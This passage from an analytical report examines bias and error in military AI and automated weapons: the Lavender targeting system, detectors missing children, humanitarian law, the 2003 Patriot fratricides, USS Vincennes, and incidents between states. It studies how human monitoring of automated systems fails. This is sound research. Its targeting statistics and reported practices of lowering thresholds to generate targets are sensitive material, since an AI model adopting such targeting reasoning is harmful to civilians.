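Human Rights Watch believes Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, a model learns from a list of known positives, here suspected militants, and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has established. It looks for characteristics that distinguish the list from everyone else, then searches for more people who have them. (Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis by Emelie Andersin, instead describes Lavender as supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. The public evidence does not settle which is right.)

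The method can work well if the list is a fair sample, but an intelligence service's list reflects whom it chose to watch. Human Rights Watch calls the method largely guesswork when applied to a whole population, which is too sweeping as a judgement of the method in general.

Suppose 100 people share a pattern of phone calls and 10 of them are on the list of known militants. If the list contains a fifth of all militants, chosen at random, about 50 of the 100 are militants. But if intelligence officers watched people with this pattern especially closely, they might already have found half of the militants who share it. Then only 20 of the 100 are militants and 80 are civilians. The training data is identical in both cases, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases without outside information.

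The labels can also be wrong because of how developers define them. An officer who worked with Lavender's data science team told +972 that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. They applied it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and to civil defence workers, who in most countries put out fires and rescue people from rubble. The officer said this made the system more likely to mark other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

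More data would not correct this mistake, and a test that used the same loose definition would count it as a success when the system marked a rescue worker.

### Moving the threshold

The Unit 8200 officer said in his lecture that people then decide how high a rating makes someone a target. A senior officer told +972 that the threshold depended partly on how many targets the army wanted. On days when no one had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

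Lowering a threshold usually adds people whose classification is less certain, and the overall error rate can understate how often those added classifications are wrong. Suppose a system marks 20,000 people at a strict threshold, 1,000 of them (5%) wrongly. At a lower threshold, it marks 37,000 people, 3,700 of them (10%) wrongly. The overall error rate has only doubled, but 2,700 of the 17,000 people added, or about 16%, were marked wrongly.

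### What a 10% error rate would mean

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. Both input figures are unconfirmed, and the result is the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed.

The figure of 3,700 is also less precise than it looks. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 14% (a 95% confidence interval), or 2,600 to 5,100 people. The sample's error rate may also not apply to the 37,000, because the threshold kept changing. Andersin gives 37,000 as a minimum, whereas +972's source gave it as a peak.

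The definition of an error matters as much as the size of the sample. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. If another 5% of the people marked were police officers or rescue workers whom the staff had counted as correctly identified, the number of civilians marked would rise from 3,700 to 5,550.

Because the system rated almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, it could make this many errors and still be right about nearly all civilians. If it wrongly marked 3,700 civilians, that would be about one in 600.

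The reported human check would have caught only some of these errors. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Officers assumed that a woman's voice meant a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They could learn very little from hearing a man's voice, because the most common mistake, according to the senior officer, was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check would therefore have removed errors about women but left those about men and boys. When the army bombed a wrongly marked man at home, it also endangered his family.

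### People the system fails to detect

Bias can also cause a system to overlook civilians. Before an attack, staff estimate how many civilians are nearby. If the system misses some of them, the attack looks less dangerous to civilians than it is.

The best measurements come from civilian software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the people in a standard set of photographs by age and sex and examined the 24 methods that scored best on a leading benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Average miss rates also differed by sex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

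Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people independently labelled the age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. The detectors missed a 20.14% higher share of children than of adults.

The wording suggests that this figure is in percentage points. If so, a detector that missed 20 in 100 adults would miss about 40 in 100 children, but if the figure is relative, it would miss 24. Overall gaps were small for sex (1.19%) and skin tone (0.44%), although the detectors missed more women than men at night. The skin-tone result comes only from the American images, because the European ones showed too few dark-skinned people.

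The public evidence on wheelchair users is mostly about missing data. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) studies software that locates a person's joints in an image. It cites a survey of 704 public collections of human movement data that found none showing disabled people doing sport, art or everyday tasks. One widely used model placed a wheelchair user's shins on their hand and failed to detect a wheelchair dancer at all. These examples do not show how often the model misses wheelchair users.

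The team then generated synthetic images of wheelchair users in sets of 70,000 frames, and further training on them improved existing models. But the simulation assumed that everyone had all four limbs, so it left out amputees, who are likely to be more common in a war zone. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers and used the images to compare seven detectors. Developers can therefore collect real images, at least in peacetime.

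These percentages don't apply directly to military drones. Street cameras film people from the side, usually at close range, while a drone may record them from above in infrared, as a few warm pixels. Skin tone matters much less in a heat image, and a wheelchair has a different outline from overhead. Unequal detection is still plausible, because children are smaller than adults and rare groups appear less often in training data. The size of any difference is unknown until somebody measures it with the drone's actual sensor.

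Unequal detection is also hard to correct. Suppose 30 adults and 20 children are sheltering in a courtyard, and a detector finds 80% of the adults and 60% of the children. It counts 36 people, 24 adults and 12 children. Staff who know it finds 80% of adults might divide 36 by 0.8 and estimate 45, which is still five too few.

Phone data can hide people in the same way. Early in the Gaza war, journalists saw an Israeli map that divided the territory into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch reports that the map drew on the locations of more than a million phones and on other surveillance data. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, or about 45 for every 100 people. Many residents, including most small children, would therefore have had no phone of their own.

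Israel had also cut the power lines. If half the phones in a block ran out of battery, a map that relied on phones alone would show the block half empty even if nobody had left. Officers told journalists that the map helped determine what actions they could take and what weapons they could use in an area.

### The legal consequences

Three of the main rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, apply to the errors that bias in AI causes, even though the law does not mention such bias.

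The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and other military objectives. A system could lead forces to break this rule if it wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, or if it recognises surrender only when both arms are above the head. People in some cultures surrender differently, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise an arm. The workshop experts broadly agreed that forces could not lawfully use such an autonomous weapon against people.

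Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. In the courtyard example, the commander would weigh that advantage against 36 lives instead of 50. The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably foresee, so an honest undercount does not automatically make an attack unlawful.

The principle of precaution requires forces to do everything feasible to verify targets and minimise civilian harm. SIPRI considers this rule especially important because a breach does not require intent, and negligently failing to take reasonable steps may be enough. Published studies show that detectors miss children, so a force that fielded a detector without testing it on children would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

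The type of system affects who must take these steps, and when. Before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders have to limit where it can operate and what it can be used against. With a decision-support system, an officer can still check a recommendation, though automation bias may weaken the check.

Andersin applies the rules to the Lavender reports and concludes that a 20-second check of a target's sex could never satisfy the principle of distinction. Her argument is strong if the reports are accurate, since the law presumes a person is a civilian when there is doubt. It would not apply to attacks in which analysts independently examined the target, as the IDF says it requires.

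A fourth rule, against "adverse distinction", comes closest to a ban on discrimination. It forbids treating people worse on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly protects prisoners and others in a warring party's power, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers targeting. If it does, a force could break it by using a system that regularly overlooks a minority when counting civilians.

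### Can unbiased data settle who may be attacked?

One objection is that some differences between groups are militarily relevant. If an armed group has no women fighters, a system that ignored sex would wrongly mark more women. Forcing it to mark men and women at equal rates would be even worse. The law itself requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and treat them differently.

Equal rates are indeed a poor goal for targeting, but a relevant characteristic can still be very weak evidence that an individual is a fighter. Suppose every fighter is an adult man and one adult man in 20 is a fighter. Sex and age would rule out all women and children, but 19 in 20 of the remaining men would be civilians. Officers could reasonably use sex to reject a target, as they reportedly did with Lavender, but not to confirm one.

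Lawyers disagree about how far forces may rely on such general profiles. According to SIPRI, some believe the law requires an individual assessment, while others believe it gives armed forces broad discretion. Even under the more permissive view, a criterion may be unlawful if it is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors.

Defenders of these systems can also argue that people are biased. The senior officer told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, and investigators with access to it can measure its errors. But it also repeats any mistake in those criteria across the whole population, whereas one soldier's prejudice affects only that soldier's decisions.

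Acheson (2025), who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, warns in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that a state could deliberately program a system to target people with certain identity markers. SIPRI's definition covers only unintentional bias, so it excludes this case. Acheson compares Lavender to US "signature strikes", in which drone operators attacked people because of their behaviour without knowing who they were, and describes Lavender as treating all men as militants. The published account does not support so broad a claim, since officers reportedly checked the sex only of people the system had already marked.

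More representative data would reduce some of the errors described here, but collecting it may require more surveillance, because developers need to learn how a local population looks, moves and communicates. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, away from populated areas. A system used this way would not have to interpret human behaviour.

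Even with perfect data, people would have to decide who counts as a fighter and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. One of +972's sources asked whether the term "operative" should include an unpaid helper or a former member. If the people who built a model counted a rescue worker as a militant, it could be equally accurate for every sex, age and ethnic group and still predict the wrong thing. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant; the IDF denies that it set such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

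## Why do human operators fail to catch a system's errors?

Operators miss a system's errors mainly because the system is usually right. After hundreds of correct results, they have little reason to check the next one. When a result is wrong, they may have only a minute to notice and nothing to check it against.

The cases already described showed signs of this failure. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and an officer described spending 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. Investigators have published much more about two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, in which crews had to judge whether an automated system was right.

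### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and confirmation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes two kinds of error to automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output too readily. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a real launcher because the software gave no alert.

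Operators can also trust a system too little, which is called algorithm aversion. For example, an operator who has dealt with two false alarms in one night may ignore a third alarm that is real.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to believe evidence that fits one's expectations and to explain away the rest. An officer who expects an attack may accept an alarm too readily, then doubt the same machine when it shows no threat. An observer might call the first mistake automation bias and the second algorithm aversion, although the same expectation caused both.

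Deferring to a machine is sometimes reasonable rather than biased. If a detector is right 99% of the time and an unaided analyst is right 90% of the time, the analyst should usually accept the detector's answer. But it is hard to recognise the few cases in which the detector is wrong.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to monitor

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that automation moves people from "in-the-loop" control, where they make most decisions themselves, to "on-the-loop" control, where they watch the machine and step in if it goes wrong. He considers people very poor at this kind of monitoring. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general described the job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by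 one minute of panic".

The more accurate a system is, the less practice its operators get at recognising its mistakes. Suppose a system classifies 50 aircraft and missiles per shift and gets one in 10,000 wrong. An operator who works 200 shifts a year will see 10,000 classifications and, on average, one error. In a given year, about 37% of operators will see no error at all. If engineers make the system ten times more accurate, about 90% will see none.

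Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A human check therefore adds less protection than it appears to. The more accurate system can still be safer overall. If the number of system errors falls from ten to one while the chance of missing each error rises from 30% to 90%, the number that get through falls from 3 to 0.9 on average.

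Operators also get slower at taking over. They lose practice at tasks the machine now does, and when something unusual happens they first have to work out what is going on. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

### The shootdown of a British Tornado

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

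A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite the failure at Dhahran, the Army came home confident in it. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defence. Years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

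Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at 17,938 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This was a requirements error, since the computer correctly applied criteria that did not suit the war.

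An identification signal should have corrected the mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. The Patriot battery sent the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew had a procedure for flying without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the equipment had failed.

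Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The Board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had shut down the Tornado's IFF completely, loading them would not have helped.

The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the track was friendly. The Board suspected that the poor connection also explained the missing Mode 1 codes, so the lack of the communications suite may have removed two safeguards.

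The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley reports that over-reliance on automation was a major contributor to both shootdowns. The crew did what the Army had taught them to do, so it would be unfair to treat this simply as their lapse. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when official procedures require too much trust in an algorithm, the fault lies with the organisation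 and not with an individual's automation bias.

### The shootdown of a US F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

By then, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but not shoot at it.

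On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. According to Hawley, radar interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters could produce such "ghost tracks".

The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found an F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

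Other accounts differ. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told a coordination centre, which wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study that found an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

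The difference affects the remedy. If an operator approved the shot, teaching operators to question recommendations might have prevented it. If the officer never meant to fire, a warning on his screen that "ready" now meant "fire" would have been more useful. Hawley's account is the most detailed and explains how an officer who wanted a second look could cause an immediate launch. However, he published it 14 years later. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

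An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the evidence looked much clearer to people who already knew that the target was a friendly jet.

### How often should a crew believe an alarm?

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's performance against missiles in 2003 a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,500 for each missile.

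When real missiles are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose Patriot detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It produces 41 false alarms and 9 real ones, so only 18% of its alarms are real. A crew should think an alarm is probably false, even though the system classifies 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly.

Suppose there are *M* missiles and *N* friendly sorties. If the system detects a share *d* of the missiles and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the sorties, the share of alarms that are real is *dM* ÷ (*dM* + *fN*). The table assumes that there are 41,000 friendly sorties and that the system detects every missile.

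| Missiles | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 96% |

The last row represents a heavy missile attack, which the Defense Science Board thought would require a largely automatic system. The machine is no more accurate than in the second row, but a crew that trusts it will nearly always be right. The Army had prepared for this kind of war, so the advice to trust the system was reasonable, but it was dangerous in the war the Army actually fought.

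Patriot's false-alarm rate is not public. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but this leaves out any false alarms that crews dismissed. Counting sorties also understates the opportunities for error, because about 60 Patriot units were deployed and several could observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the possible number of observations in the millions, so even a very low error rate per observation could cause an accident.

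The number of missiles is uncertain too. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that crews had not fired at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). If those six also set off alarms, 15 of 56 alarms in the example would be real, or 27%.

The kind of alarm that led to the Tornado's loss was probably even less likely to be real. The spokesperson said Iraq had launched two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile, and listed no anti-radiation missiles. If that list was complete, every anti-radiation alarm in the war was false. The crew could not have known this on the fourth day of the war, but the people who set the classification criteria could have considered what Iraq was likely to fire.

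Firing can be the right choice even when an alarm is probably false. Suppose that ignoring a real missile would kill ten people and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill two. If 18% of alarms are real, ignoring an alarm leads to 1.8 deaths on average and firing leads to 1.64, so the choice is almost even. More evidence would help the crew much more than a general instruction to be sceptical. For example, if 95% of friendly aircraft answered an IFF signal correctly, the 41 false alarms would fall to about two, and 9 of the remaining 11 alarms would be real.

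The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" in practice. Exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### USS Vincennes

The Patriot crews acted on wrong information from a machine, whereas the crew of the US warship Vincennes misread data that was largely correct. On 3 July 1988, near the Strait of Hormuz, they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

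The ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

The Navy and Congress attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfilment", a form of confirmation bias in which people fit what they see to a situation they already expect. The Vincennes was in the area to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships, so its crew had reason to expect trouble. Ding notes that later studies dispute this explanation and put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

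The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the mid-1970s for adding a rate-of-change indicator. If the altitude rises from 9,000 to 11,000 feet while the range falls from 20 to 13 miles, an operator who mistakes the falling range for the altitude will report a descent. Some investigators think the crew made this mistake.

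Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically changed the number it used to label the airliner from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the crew. It may have given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If the crew then asked about 4474, they would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Ding's more detailed account supports only the claim that the altitude data was accurate. If the airliner's track number had changed, the crew's mistake was to trust the computer's data on track 4474. The case for algorithm aversion is therefore weak, though confirmation bias remains a plausible explanation.

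The official inquiry concentrated on the people aboard. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in its 153 pages and none to RCA.

### Two experiments on aircraft identification

Accidents show what happened when a check failed, but not how often people accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often they do in an experiment published in 2024. The participants were 9,000 adults from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

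Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. They gave a first answer and could change it after receiving advice, though some rounds had no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

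Participants were more likely to change their answers when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

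| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The paper therefore calls the cadets better calibrated. Their response to the description was sensible, but the advice was right equally often under both descriptions. The experiment measured how cadets responded to a label, because they had no way to learn how accurate the adviser was.

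Differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, little better than guessing between two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of ability.

The results don't support the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. The 516 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice seem to include those in which the advice matched their first answer. The advice would have been correct in about half of the 516, or 258, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice can hardly have rejected correct advice in 89% of the 258 rounds. In most of them, they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

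### What the experiments cannot show about combat

The AI adviser in these experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas Patriot's crews were watching a machine that was nearly always right. No participant had to spot a first error after months of correct results. If reliable automation makes people less watchful, a 12-minute survey will probably understate the danger.

The participants also answered alone and faced no danger. The cadets received a little course credit for taking part, and a wrong answer hurt no one. A Patriot crew works under a commander and a firing doctrine, and its members may die if they ignore a real missile. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after advice had appeared.

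Even the comparison between the two groups has limits. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they were students rather than experienced operators. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

### Would training help?

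Better training is the obvious remedy, because the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Since 2003, it has added situations like the shootdowns to the course and shown trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends exercises in which an AI gives plausible but wrong advice. These would give operators experience with errors, which they rarely get from using a reliable system.

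The Patriot record suggests that such changes are hard to carry out. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory followed one unit as it prepared to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When tests did not follow the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

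More realistic training would probably reduce errors, but it cannot keep a person equally alert through months when nothing goes wrong. A crew that expects a planted error in every exercise may also behave differently on a quiet night in the field.

### Would a better display help?

Small Wars Journal also recommends that screens show how uncertain a classification is, when the sensors last updated and whether the model has encountered similar conditions before. Its example is a display that reads "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". An operator with a minute to decide could make little use of this, especially because the range extends to an impossible 107%.

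A more useful display might show how many recent alarms of the same type turned out to be real. This would give the crew the base rate, which a confidence score may not reflect. However, someone would have to find out afterwards whether each alarm was real, which is difficult in a war. A display also cannot show uncertainty that the software has failed to estimate, as with the overconfident Air Force program described earlier.

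Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to understand. The best-supported changes are therefore specific ones, such as an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, or a warning that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Each would have addressed a known source of confusion.

Developers need to hear about such problems early, because by the time crews can try a finished system, changing its basic design may be too expensive. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements was a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

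### Would independent checks or more time help?

A second check is useful only if it draws on different information. According to Central Command, the coordination centre repeated the battery's mistake about the F/A-18. An IFF reply is better evidence because it comes from the aircraft itself. The commander who reviewed the Board's findings on the Tornado's loss recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any IFF failure. The advantage of these measures is that they do not rely on a tired operator becoming suspicious.

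According to Brookings, the Army also now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In the two 2003 shootdowns, Patriot was responding to a supposed anti-radiation missile and a supposed ballistic missile, so this rule alone would not have prevented either.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, recommends "tactical patience", in which a force accepts more risk to a machine so that the machine can move closer and identify the target. This suits an uncrewed vehicle better than a Patriot battery with soldiers inside. Extra time also helps little if no new information arrives, and a crew that examines every target may be overwhelmed in a mass missile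 attack.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that a ballistic missile would often arrive before the crews got permission, and that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The effect of the delay was never tested, because there were no more ballistic missiles for the crews to stop.

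## What can a military AI failure do to relations between states?

A military AI failure can damage relations between states because the injured state has to judge whether somebody intended the harm without seeing what caused it. The state responsible may know it was an accident, but it must convince a government that has reason to distrust it, often without revealing how its system works.

In Puscas's scenario, a surveillance drone strays over a disputed border when its guidance fails. The neighbour sees an intruder on radar but can't tell whether it is a drone that has malfunctioned, a spying mission or a test of air defences. The drone's owner would probably claim a malfunction in all three cases, so the neighbour learns little from the claim.

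Two earlier accidents show how governments have handled this problem, though neither involved AI.

### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people, according to US testimony published by the USC US-China Institute. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

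China treated the bombing as deliberate. At its request, the Security Council met about ten hours after the attack. China's representative, Qin Huasun, read a statement saying NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999). Crowds damaged US diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. Susan Shirk, a State Department official, said on 20 May that China had ended cooperation "in pretty much every area" (USIA's *5/20 DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations* (1999)).

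The two presidents had a hotline, set up the year before, but President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call at first. They spoke on 14 May, a week after the bombing, and Clinton apologised again, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The full explanation took almost six weeks. On 16 June Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, told Chinese officials in Beijing about three failures, which the U.S. State Department's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999) sets out:

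- An intelligence officer had only a street address for the procurement agency. He estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a method too rough for aiming bombs, and picked out the embassy by mistake.
- The databases for checking targets, including the no-strike list, still had the embassy at its old address. It had moved in 1996.
- Nobody who reviewed the target noticed either mistake.

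One intelligence officer doubted the location and called colleagues, but his concerns never reached senior managers. At Minab, an analyst's remark about a changed building also never reached the people choosing targets.

Chinese officials were "underwhelmed" by Pickering's diagrams and slides, according to Time's *Trying to Build Bridges in China, but Burning Others*. They had some reason to be, since the United States had been advertising the precision of its bombing and now claimed that several separate checks had failed on one building. The strike was also the only one in the campaign whose target the CIA had nominated. CIA director George Tenet called the bombing a "tragic mistake" in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) and took ultimate responsibility for intelligence's part in it, but China could not inspect the agency's files to confirm his account.

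The US government also explained itself badly. Time reports that US officials gave the public no details of Pickering's presentation until China's state news agency had outlined it. An internal memo, released as the CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (2009), records that when officials planned the trip, nobody volunteered to accompany Pickering from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, whose staff could have answered technical questions.

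In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and in December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to US missions. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Military talks had resumed that January, so the worst of the rupture lasted about eight months, but China never accepted the US explanation.

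The US account is plausible, because outdated records and reviewers who shared bad data caused much the same error at Minab. In 1999, however, the Chinese government had to weigh improbable incompetence against the simpler explanation of hostility, and its only evidence of incompetence came from the United States.

### India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan

At 6:43 pm Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object over India. The object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 pm, damaging property but killing nobody. The next day Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, described it as an unarmed supersonic missile and asked India to explain. Most analysts think it was a BrahMos cruise missile.

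India did not publicly admit the launch until the evening of 11 March, two days later. Its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, expressed regret and announced an inquiry. Pakistan asked why India had not warned it immediately, since the two armies have a hotline. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles or accidents.

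Seven minutes may have been too short for India to warn Pakistan before the missile landed, but a call within the hour could have spared Pakistan's commanders two days of guessing. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong.

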